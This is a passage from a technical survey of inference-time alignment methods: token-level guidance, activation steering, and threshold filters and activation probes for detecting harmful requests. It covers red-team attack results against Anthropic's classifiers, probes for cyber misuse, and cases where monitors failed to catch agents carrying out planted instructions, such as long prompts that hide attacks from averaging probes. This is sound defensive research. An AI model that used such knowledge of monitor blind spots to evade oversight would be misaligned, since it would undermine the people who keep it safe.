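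A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, which is too many to score at every step. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score only the policy's ten most probable tokens. Even so, with a scorer as large as the policy, generation takes about ten times as much compute.

### What an unfinished answer is worth

An ordinary reward model has had little training on fragments such as "The president is Jacob". It may give this one a low score because the text is incomplete or seems to name the wrong person, even though the policy might go on to write "The president is Jacob Zuma's successor, Cyril Ramaphosa".

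A prefix (the text so far) should therefore get the score that the finished answer can be expected to get:

V(prefix) = average of r(whole answer), over the policy's continuations of the prefix

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a prefix this way, with a scorer that gives 1 to safe answers and 0 to unsafe ones, so V is the probability that the answer will end up safe. If the scorer in the example gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, a value of 0.1 for "Jacob" means that one continuation in ten gets the name right.

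Even a perfect V does not reproduce the ideal policy π* exactly, because π* depends on the average of exp(w × r) over continuations, which favours prefixes with uncertain outcomes. Suppose one token always leads to a final score of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 equally often. Both have V = 0.5. With w = 5, the averages of exp(5r) are 12.2 and 74.7, so π* favours the second token by a factor of about six. With w = 1, the factor is only 1.13. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* points out, the exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation, so all token-level methods rely on some approximation.

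#### Learned value functions

One approximation is to train a network to predict the final score from each prefix. The training data consists of complete answers and their scores R. For an answer with T tokens, the simplest loss compares the prediction V_t at every token with R:

(1/T) × Σ (V_t − R)²

One answer's final score is a noisy target, because the same prefix could have ended differently. But the average minimises squared error, so with enough data the network's predictions approach the expected final score, tilted slightly towards shorter answers by the factor 1/T. The data should come from the policy itself, because answers from other models would train the network to predict how those models' continuations would score.

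Hu and colleagues found that networks trained with this loss gave nearly the same value to every token after the first few. Their alternative, the aggregate value-matching loss, compares only the average prediction with the final score:

((1/T) × Σ V_t − R)²

If the reward R is 1 and the predictions for four tokens are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the aggregate loss is 0 because the predictions average 1, while the per-token loss is 0.2. The aggregate loss therefore allows predicted values to differ along the answer.

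Hu and colleagues compared both losses with two older methods. ARGS applies an ordinary reward model directly to the partial text, and Transfer Q* looks ahead by generating continuations. Each method guided every token of the answers to 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 general requests from AlpacaEval. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters then scored the finished answers. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

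| Policy and requests | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value function, per-token loss | Value function, aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, general | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

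On general requests, ARGS and Transfer Q* did worse than no guidance. The comparison somewhat favours the value functions, because they were trained on scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while the older methods used reward models matched to the small policies. The evaluating model also belongs to the same Skywork series as the reward models used for guidance, so it may share their errors. Both concerns matter less when comparing the two losses, because both value functions were trained on scores from the same reward model.

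It is less clear what the aggregate loss teaches. Many different sets of values have the same average, so the loss does not force any single V_t towards the expected final score. To check that the values were not arbitrary, Hu and colleagues inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into answers and compared the values at the inserted tokens with those at all the others. With the phrase halfway through an answer, Qwen3 1.7B's value function gave the inserted tokens values 4.8 standard deviations lower under the aggregate loss and 1.3 lower under the per-token loss. (When the phrase came first, the per-token loss produced the larger drop.)

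This test rewards a value function whose score recovers as soon as the nonsense ends. But the nonsense remains in the finished answer, so the expected final score should stay low. The aggregate loss seems to produce something closer to a rating of the current few words than a prediction of the final score. Such a rating can still work for guidance, because each step compares candidates that follow the same text.

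#### Autoregressive reward models

A value function with one output needs a separate evaluation for each candidate token, while an autoregressive reward model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. It is itself a language model, and its score for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. Developers can train it on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only a total score for each complete answer. GenARM, a 2025 method, works this way.

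During generation, the developer multiplies the reward model's log-probability for each token by a weight w and adds the result to the policy's log-probability. Suppose the policy gives "Jacob" 60%, "Cyril" 30% and "currently" 10%, while the reward model gives them 5%, 60% and 20%. With w = 1, adding the log-probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.03, 0.18 and 0.02. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 13%, 78% and 9%.

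This design can represent any ranking of complete answers to a prompt, because subtracting a suitable constant turns any set of scores into log-probabilities. But its values for prefixes may be wrong, because the token scores depend on which continuations are probable under the reward model, and those continuations may have different probabilities under the policy.

#### Scoring whole continuations

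A developer can also estimate V directly by having the policy finish the answer several times from each candidate token and averaging the scores. The reward model then scores only complete answers. However, this takes a great deal of computation. For a 256-token answer with ten candidates at each step, even one continuation per candidate means generating about 330,000 tokens.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, reduce the cost by revising one complete answer instead of evaluating every token. Their method, energy-based decoding, has five steps:

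1. Sample four answers, score them, and start from the best. The mean and standard deviation of the four scores set the scale for what follows.
2. Divide the current answer into blocks and choose a boundary between two blocks at random.
3. Keep the text before the boundary and let the policy write a new ending.
4. Score the complete new answer. Accept it if its score is higher. If its score is lower by d standard deviations, accept it with probability exp(−βd).
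5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

With β = 1, the method has a 37% chance of accepting an answer that is one standard deviation worse. Accepting some worse answers keeps the method from simply maximizing the score. If the choice of boundary doesn't depend on the current answer, the distribution of answers approaches π* as the number of repetitions grows.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on models that had not been trained to follow instructions. It raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.8 to 44.5, and Qwen2.5-7B's average on tasks with checkable answers from 0.398 to 0.557. Such models often continue a prompt as if it were a document, so part of the gain comes from getting them to answer at all. A trained assistant has less to gain because it already answers prompts.

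### How token guidance compares with selection

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* compares best-of-n with three token-level methods, CD-Q, ARGS and PARGS, using Llama 3.2 3B and 1,024 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. Best-of-n balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best. When larger reward and cost models graded the answers, all three token-level methods were less harmful but also less helpful than the unguided policy. CD-Q, which uses a learned value function, was the strongest of the three, and it scored much better when GPT-4o-mini did the grading. ARGS and PARGS still scored poorly on helpfulness. PARGS trains a reward model on partial answers by assuming that every prefix of a preferred answer is better than the matching prefix of the rejected one.

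Hu and colleagues got a result more favourable to guidance. In most of their settings, guiding about 20% of the tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the compute. But they ranked the eight answers with their token-level value function rather than the reward model whose scores it was trained on. Best-of-n might have done better with a scorer designed for complete answers.

The policy's own ability also limits what guidance can achieve. With 20–40% of tokens guided, Qwen3 base models matched their instruction-trained versions on most benchmarks. Llama 3 base models matched theirs on safety but fell short on helpfulness and honesty. Hu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the base models' lack of fluency.

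### Limiting the damage from wrong scores

Because the rule exponentiates scores, a large weight w magnifies errors in them. Einbinder and colleagues calculate that if every value is wrong by at most η, the share of probability that ends up on the wrong tokens in one step can reach tanh(wη/2). For η = 0.1, that is 5% with w = 1 and 24% with w = 5. The next step then continues from whatever token the policy drew.

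A proposed alternative replaces the exponential with a cut-off. The policy may choose only tokens whose value is at least c, and the permitted tokens keep their original relative probabilities. In the example, c = 0.4 removes "Jacob" and leaves "Cyril" with 75% and "currently" with 25%. An error of 0.1 in any of the three values would not change this result, but errors in values close to c can admit a bad token or exclude a good one. If no token reaches the cut-off, the policy has nothing to choose from.

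With exact values, the cut-off also limits how often the method interferes without need. If the unguided policy gives a safe answer to every prompt with probability p, the rule alters at most this share of its safe answers:

[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.4, the limit is 7.4%. The proof does not cover learned values, so Einbinder and colleagues set the cut-off for a real value function using a held-out sample of safe answers.

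Another way to reduce damage is to intervene less often. Hu and colleagues guide a token only when the policy's next-token distribution has high entropy, with probability spread over several options. Guiding 20–80% of tokens usually gave the best results. When they guided every token, a larger weight sometimes lowered the quality of Qwen3's answers to general requests. Guiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well, so the benefit comes partly from which tokens are guided. Entropy is still an imperfect criterion, because a policy can put most of its probability on a harmful token.

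The effect on fluency varies by task. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of word statistics instead of a learned scorer. Its method, SWAI, adds a fixed bonus to any of the policy's likely tokens that are typical of the desired style. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, SWAI raised the share of texts at the requested reading level from 37% with prompting to 85%. It also reduced perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is; lower usually means more fluent) from 12.0 to 8.9. On politeness, accuracy rose from 57% to 77%, but perplexity increased from 18.6 to 25.9.

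### Changing the activations

Activation steering acts earlier, inside the network. At a chosen layer, the developer replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a vector with the same number of entries as h and α sets the strength of the change. The remaining layers then process the altered state as usual.

#### Fixed contrastive vectors

The simplest way to obtain the vector v is to collect activations from examples with and without a behaviour and subtract one average from the other. The same vector is then used for every prompt and token, which takes almost no extra compute. No scorer runs after the vector is computed, so the steering strength doesn't adjust when a prompt needs more or less.

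*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by computing a strength, α, for each token. It sets a limit at the distance that contains 95% of activations, measured from the centre of the examples that show the behaviour. It then uses the largest α that keeps the steered activation within that limit. The limit is a Mahalanobis distance, which allows more movement in directions where activations vary more.

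On seven datasets, the method from Vogels and colleagues raised Gemma 2 2B's average on SPI, a measure of steering performance, from 0.43 with the stronger of two fixed settings to 0.70. Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from 0.22 to 0.29, and a rival method that adjusts the strength using a probe's predicted error reached 0.34 on that model. Vogels and colleagues also report that their method achieved the best overall compromise between steering performance and perplexity.

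#### Following a scorer's gradient

The steering direction, as well as its strength, can vary from token to token. *Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gets the direction from the gradient of a scorer that takes the policy's activations as input. The paper's main policy is Open-Reasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe activations with a small set of features and to rebuild them from those features. It turns the hidden state at layer 20 into ten numbers. The scorer is a small Transformer trained on sequences of these features, one for each piece of reasoning. Every token is labeled 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if wrong. This is the per-token training described above for value functions, applied to features instead of text.

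At each new token, the method works as follows:

1. Encode the hidden state h as a feature vector z.
2. Score z, which gives an estimated probability that the final answer will be correct.
3. Leave the token alone unless this score is low or the policy gave a low probability to its top choice for the previous token.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the score with respect to z, rescale it to length 1, and move z a distance α along it. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
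5. Multiply the total change in z by the autoencoder's decoding matrix and add the result to h.

Suppose there were only two features, with z = (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient were (0.3, 0.4). The gradient has length 0.5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). A step with α = 0.1 changes z by (0.06, 0.08). The method then adds 0.06 times the first feature's direction and 0.08 times the second's to the hidden state. It decodes only the change because ten features cannot capture everything in a hidden state with thousands of numbers, and replacing the hidden state with a decoding of all of z would erase the rest.

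The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with at most 4,000 tokens per answer.

| Benchmark | No steering | Steering at every token | Steering only when step 3 permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| IneqMath | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.3 | 30.8 | 39.4 |

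Steering at every token reduced accuracy on two of the six benchmarks, and on five of them with a smaller policy of 1.5 billion parameters. Steering only selected tokens improved accuracy on all six for both policies. It steered 28% of tokens and took 1.35 times as long as ordinary generation. Some of the gains are based on few problems. Each AIME set has 30, so an increase of ten percentage points is three more correct answers. In a larger and more convincing comparison of 398 paired attempts, steering corrected about 69 wrong answers and made about 31 right ones wrong.

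The scorer's gradient may well be unreliable over steps this large. The average change in z at a steered token had length 1.24. On MATH-500, the highest value of any single feature was 0.58, and a vector with all ten features at their maxima would have length 1.31. If these figures use the same scale, a typical correction is about as large as the features' whole natural range. Rescaling the gradient adds to this risk, because the method takes a full-sized step even where the score hardly changes. On AIME 2024, accuracy peaked at moderate step sizes.

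The problem is especially clear with a linear probe. If r = w · h + b, where w is now the probe's list of weights, the gradient with respect to h is w everywhere. Following it means adding a fixed vector to h. The score rises as the developer adds more of that vector, whatever happens to the text, so a higher score after steering is not evidence of a better answer.

#### Searching with a black-box evaluator

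Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, need only a score for each complete answer. The evaluator can be a reward model or a set of software tests, with no gradient at all. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector u_t to the last hidden state at each position t, just before the policy turns that state into token probabilities. It finds these vectors anew for every prompt:

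1. Start with all the vectors at zero.
2. Generate K answers with the current vectors and score them.
3. Compare each answer's score with the average of the others. Adjust the vectors to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.
4. Pull the vectors back towards zero with a penalty for changing the policy's behaviour.
5. After N rounds, return the highest-scoring of all K × N answers.

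The penalty in step 4 approximates the KL divergence. It equals half the variance of the changes in the logits (the numbers that the policy converts into probabilities), with each token weighted by its original probability. Suppose two tokens each have probability 50%. Raising one logit by 1 gives a penalty of 0.125, close to the exact divergence of 0.111 nats. Raising both by 1 gives a penalty of 0 because the probabilities don't change. A penalty on the length of u_t would be above 0 in both cases. The approximation is accurate only for small vectors.

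The experiments compared MISVO with best-of-n using the same number of answers, 256 or 1,024 depending on the policy. On conversational prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, MISVO scored higher than best-of-n with all four policies, for example 9.29 against 8.70 with the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5. But the same reward model guided the search and judged the result, so these scores measure only the proxy reward. Programming problems are a better check because the score is the share of tests passed. On these, MISVO raised the average from 70.3% to 73.9% with LFM2.5 and from 73.9% to 76.1% with Gemma 3 4B, but made no difference with Llama 3 8B.

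These gains require more compute than best-of-n uses for the same number of answers. On LFM2.5, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and 10.7 GB of memory, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 GB for best-of-256. In 49 seconds, best-of-n could have sampled about twice as many answers.

It also moves the policy much further. Entesari and colleagues measured a divergence of 47.5 nats for the final steered policy on text written by the reference policy, compared with 162 nats without the penalty. The divergence of best-of-256 is at most 4.5 nats. The two measurements are not identical, since steering also changes which text the policy sees later, but a tenfold gap leaves much more room for exploiting errors in the reward model. MISVO's answers were about as varied as those of best-of-n and about as close in topic to the prompt, but neither measure would reveal such exploitation.

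The three approaches differ mainly in what they require from the scorer:

| | Fixed contrastive vector | Latent Reward Steering | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | Difference between average activations | Gradient at the current activation | Trial and error with scored answers |
| Direction varies with | Nothing | Each token | Each prompt and position |
| Requirement | Examples with and without the behaviour | A scorer that reads the policy's activations | A score for each complete answer |
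| Extra cost | Almost none | 35% more time | About twice the time of best-of-256, and three times the memory |

### Using another model's representations

Latent Reward Steering can add the scorer's gradient to the policy because the scorer reads the policy's own features. A separate reward model has its own activations, which may differ in length from the policy's. Even when the lengths match, the numbers have no shared meaning, because two networks can store the same information in different coordinates or in different mixtures of coordinates. A direction that represents honesty in the reward model may therefore have an unrelated effect, or no useful effect, in the policy.

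A developer also cannot backpropagate directly from the reward model's score to the policy's activations, because the reward model takes text as input and picking a token is a discrete choice that blocks the gradient. MISVO instead estimates the effect of its vectors from sampled answers.

A separate reward model's representations might still be usable. If the reward model and the policy started from the same base model, their coordinates were once identical, but training changes both networks, so the developer has to check how much of the match survives. If they started from different base models, the developer can run both on the same texts and fit a mapping from one set of activations to the other. A mapping that predicts activations accurately on ordinary text may still fail for steered activations, and its accuracy doesn't show that the translated direction will change the policy's behaviour.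 The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Entesari and colleagues provide no evidence on whether these approaches work, because neither method uses a separate reward model's internal features.

It may be simpler to train a small scorer to predict the separate reward model's scores from the policy's activations. The scorer's gradient would then be in the policy's activation space, but following it may not improve the answers.

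### Detecting a behaviour and causing it

Activations that indicate a behaviour very well can still work poorly for producing it. Ye, Ran and colleagues show this in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) by changing only the source of the activations used to build steering vectors. They tested three instruction-trained models on four kinds of task: mentioning a given subject, adopting a style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the behaviour and remained readable.

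A vector for steering a model towards emoji-filled answers can be taken from answers that already contain many emoji, by averaging the model's internal state over all their tokens. It can also be taken from a prompt that asks for emoji, using the state at the last token before the answer begins. Vectors from finished answers succeeded 19.8% of the time on average, and vectors from the end of the prompt 47.6%. Both figures use the best layers and strengths found in a search, so a developer with one fixed setting should expect lower success rates. The gap suggests that steering works better with the state that prepares a behaviour than with the state after it, which mostly reflects that the behaviour has happened. Ye and colleagues also found that when vectors from answers did work, they pointed partly in the same direction as vectors from the preparatory state.

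*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) illustrates the reason with a small neural network, not a language model, that moves through a grid to a goal it can reach by an upper or a lower route. At the square where the routes divide, the network's activations are the same whichever way it is about to go, so subtracting the activations for one route from those for the other gives zero. The activations differ only after that square, and the differences encode where the network is rather than what made it go there.

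Without steering, the network took the upper route 43% of the time. A contrastive vector designed to favour that route gave 41%, and the gradient of a classifier that recognised the routes gave 45%, as did a random vector. Poupart and colleagues then computed how the activations at each step affected the probability of the action taken, and weighted these gradients by whether the outcome was the desired one. Steering with the resulting vector raised the share to 82%.

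Similarly, in a language model, two answers to the same prompt have identical activations until the first token at which they differ, so a contrast between them can only come from that token onward. A prompt with an instruction and one without it already produce different activations before the answer begins. This may be why the end of the prompt was such a good source in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

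A scorer trained on correct and incorrect reasoning may learn to recognise easy problems, because they produce more correct answers. Moving the activations towards those typical of easy problems would then raise the score without improving the reasoning. Li and colleagues show that correct reasoning generally gets higher scores than incorrect reasoning, but a detector of difficulty would produce the same pattern. In their paired attempts, steering corrected more than twice as many answers as it made wrong, which is better evidence that the gradient does something useful.

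## Blocking answers whose score crosses a threshold

A filter compares the score of a single prompt or answer with a fixed threshold, and blocks, replaces or escalates the text if the score is too high (for a harm classifier) or too low (for a reward model). A filter can reject every answer, whereas best-of-n always returns one of its n answers, even if all of them are bad.

A drawback of filtering is that scores must be comparable across prompts, not just among answers to the same prompt, because the filter applies the same threshold to every prompt.

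### Scores that mean the same for every prompt

Suppose a reward model scores a harmless answer 2 and a harmful answer 0 on one prompt, and a harmless answer −1 and a harmful answer −3 on another. Best-of-n picks the harmless answer both times, but no single threshold passes both harmless answers and blocks both harmful ones. A threshold of −0.5, for example, passes both answers to the first prompt and blocks both answers to the second.

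*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on learning from preferences without a separate reward model, proves that Bradley–Terry training does not determine the constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so this constant can differ between prompts. A developer could therefore use a reward model for selection and training for years without noticing that its scores are useless as a cut-off.

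*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well thresholds transfer to new data. For each of six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it set a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers. The same thresholds kept 26–35% of the answers in the other half, but 46–60% in a second dataset, HelpSteer2, for five of the six models. Some of that increase could reflect better answers, but either way, a developer who had planned to keep 30% would keep far more.

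When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separately generated answers, the top 30% of HelpSteer answers became less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The loss doesn't constrain the constant added to each prompt's scores, but in practice these constants carry some information about which prompts get good answers. Training on absolute ratings worked better. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned each prompt's average rating selected answers 0.12 points more helpful than those selected by a model trained without the averages, although the second model ranked answers within a prompt slightly more accurately.

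Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, anchor the scores by letting annotators reject all the answers on offer. Rejection has a fixed score of 0, and the probability that an annotator picks answer i is

exp(R_i) / [1 + Σ exp(R_j)], summed over all the answers on offer

If two answers score 1 and −1, the annotator is predicted to pick the first 67% of the time, pick the second 9% of the time, and reject both 24% of the time. Adding a constant to both scores would change the predicted rejection rate, so the data now determine the zero point. A score above 0 means annotators are more likely to accept the answer than to reject it.

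Most purpose-built filters learn from labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" instead, and output a probability. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the texts given 90% are harmful. Calibration on the training data does not carry over to traffic with a different share of harmful requests. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A threshold of 50% therefore has no special meaning, and developers choose a threshold based on the errors they can tolerate.

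### From a definition to a threshold

Building a filter starts with a written definition of the violation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) uses a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The difficult cases are requests that can serve good or bad ends. The policy in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) always permits defensive work such as writing patches, always forbids deploying worms or stealing credentials, and treats dual-use work such as network scanning according to its purpose.

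The developer then needs labeled examples. Anthropic used language models to generate most of its examples from the constitution, which makes it easy to produce new data when the rules change. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI combined conversations from an automated attacker with deployment data and purchased data. A language model split each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation, and answered a series of policy questions about each chunk. If different plausible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk stayed unlabeled. Labeling chunks separately allows a harmful request and the refusal that follows it to have different labels. Probes trained on chunk labels were better than probes trained on one label per conversation at locating harm within a conversation, but worse at detecting whether the conversation contained any harm.

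Developers usually choose the threshold by setting a maximum false-positive rate. They score a sample of harmless traffic and pick the score that only that share of the sample exceeds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) instead chooses the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity.

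A small sample can produce a bad threshold by luck. Suppose the budget is 5% and the developer uses the highest of m harmless scores as the threshold. The true false-positive rate will exceed 5% only if all m scores happen to fall below the true 95th percentile, which has probability 0.95^m. Keeping this risk under 5% requires

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

or 59 examples, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates. By the same formula, a 1% budget takes 299 examples and a 0.1% budget takes 2,995. The examples must be independent, so ten messages from one conversation do not count as ten.

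If a filter checks an agent's work several times during a task, the limit on false alarms has to apply to the whole task rather than to each check. With ten checks that each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the rate for the whole task at 5%, the rate for each check must be about 0.5%.

Researchers often summarise a scorer by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a filter uses only one, usually among the highest scores. Gao tested probes that predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in its data. One had an AUROC of 0.92, yet with a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Other monitors in the same test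 had thresholds set to allow 10% false alarms, but raised them in 19–20% of cases. The test was small, and each case covered ten attempts at a task, so the exact rates would differ elsewhere. It still shows that developers need to measure errors at the chosen threshold, on data not used to set it.

Finally, the developer decides what happens when the filter flags an answer. The simplest option is to block it. A filter that scores text during generation can also stop an answer partway through. Resampling until an answer passes avoids leaving the user with nothing, but gives the filter more chances to miss a bad answer. Suppose half of the policy's answers to some prompt are bad, and the filter catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Blocking shows the user a bad answer 5% of the time, while resampling shows one 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.495), or 9.2%, of the time.

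Rho and Lee limit the number of attempts. Their method generates a small batch, returns the best answer if its score clears a calibrated threshold, and otherwise generates another batch. If the sampling budget runs out, the system can pass the request to a person. In a test on writing film reviews with the right sentiment, a strict threshold cut the number of unacceptable answers returned by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-n. A setting that accepted the first good-enough answer made generation 22% faster.

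### Rare violations and two-stage filters

If 1,000 of a million requests are bad, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 / 10,890, or 8%. If bad requests were ten times rarer, the same filter's precision would be below 1%.

Blocking all 10,890 requests would mostly affect people who had done nothing wrong. The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a first stage that takes little compute scores every request and a more accurate second stage checks only those the first one flags. This example assumes that the second stage keeps 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

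| | Bad requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Both stages | 855 | About 500 | 63% |

The cascade makes 45 fewer correct catches and raises about 9,500 fewer false alarms. The second stage runs on 1.1% of requests. If it uses 100 times as much compute per request as the first stage, the cascade uses about 2% of the compute needed to run the second stage on every request.

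The 5% figure applies to harmless requests that the first stage has already wrongly flagged, which are harder than average to classify. A second stage that makes the same mistakes as the first will keep many more of them flagged. A scorer that takes little compute is therefore best paired with one that makes different mistakes, even if another is slightly more accurate overall.

### Anthropic's classifiers

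The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers used two language models as filters, one for prompts and one for answers. The answer filter ran during generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that this system increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

The successor paper compares four designs, all aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first re-creates the 2025 approach. The second is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt because an answer's meaning can depend on the question. The third puts a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The fourth uses a linear probe on the policy's activations as the first stage.

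Anthropic paid people to attack each system. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Compute, relative to the 2025 approach | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
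| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last reduction in compute comes from replacing the small classifier with a probe. The small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one and runs on all traffic, while the large one runs on about 10%. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two together take 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, so the total is about 0.055, or about an eighth as much.

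The robustness figures are less certain. At the rate of the 2025 approach, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. The questions and payments also changed between tests. The re-creation already refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the newer designs account for little of the fall in refusals from 0.38%. Nobody labeled the production traffic, so these rates include correct refusals as well as false alarms.

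The probe scores every token as the policy generates it, using activations from all layers, and a moving average smooths out isolated spikes. When the average crosses a low threshold, the system runs the large classifier and combines the two:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 2 (88% after the sigmoid) and the classifier's is −3 (5%), the combined logit is −0.25 (44%). Fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe escalates end in a refusal. On recorded attacks, averaging a probe with a language-model classifier worked better than averaging two such classifiers, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other.

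Each label used to train such a probe applies to a whole exchange. If a conversation begins harmlessly and later turns harmful, treating every token as harmful teaches the probe to flag the harmless beginning. A value function for guidance should predict where an answer is heading, but a filter that does so will interrupt many harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed logit. For three tokens with logits of −2, 0 and 2, the weights are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. The probe can then give a harmless beginning a low score while adding almost nothing to the loss, whereas a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs nearly the full loss.

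### Probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and tested them on prompts that were often close to a million tokens long. Their work informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
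|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The six hardly differ on short prompts, so a developer who tested only on those would have no reason to prefer one over another. On long prompts, averaging hides the attack, because a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only about 1/9,000 of an average over 900,000 tokens. Taking the highest-scoring tokens causes false alarms instead, since a longer prompt offers more chances for some harmless token to score high. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores within windows of ten tokens, using learned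 weights, and takes the highest window.

The cascade uses two thresholds. The probe classifies cases that score below the lower one or above the upper one, and Gemini Flash classifies the rest. When Flash handled 8% of cases, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. A cascade could outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

Alfano and colleagues tried to make a probe accurate enough to work without a second stage. Their Iris Cyber Probe has about 350,000 parameters and monitors Beam, a model with 501 billion. It keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each token's score can depend on what came earlier. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, while the language model Kimi K3, used as a text monitor, detected 72.7%. The probe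 had the advantage of training on over a million chunks labeled by the same procedure as the test set, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy and one call per chunk.

How well the probe performs, including against text classifiers, depends on the traffic. At the same setting, it flagged 5.4% of the harmless test conversations, many of which concerned security, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. On isolated requests from a separate cybersecurity benchmark, all three text classifiers in the study detected more harm than the probe did at low false-positive rates.

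### What a probe saves

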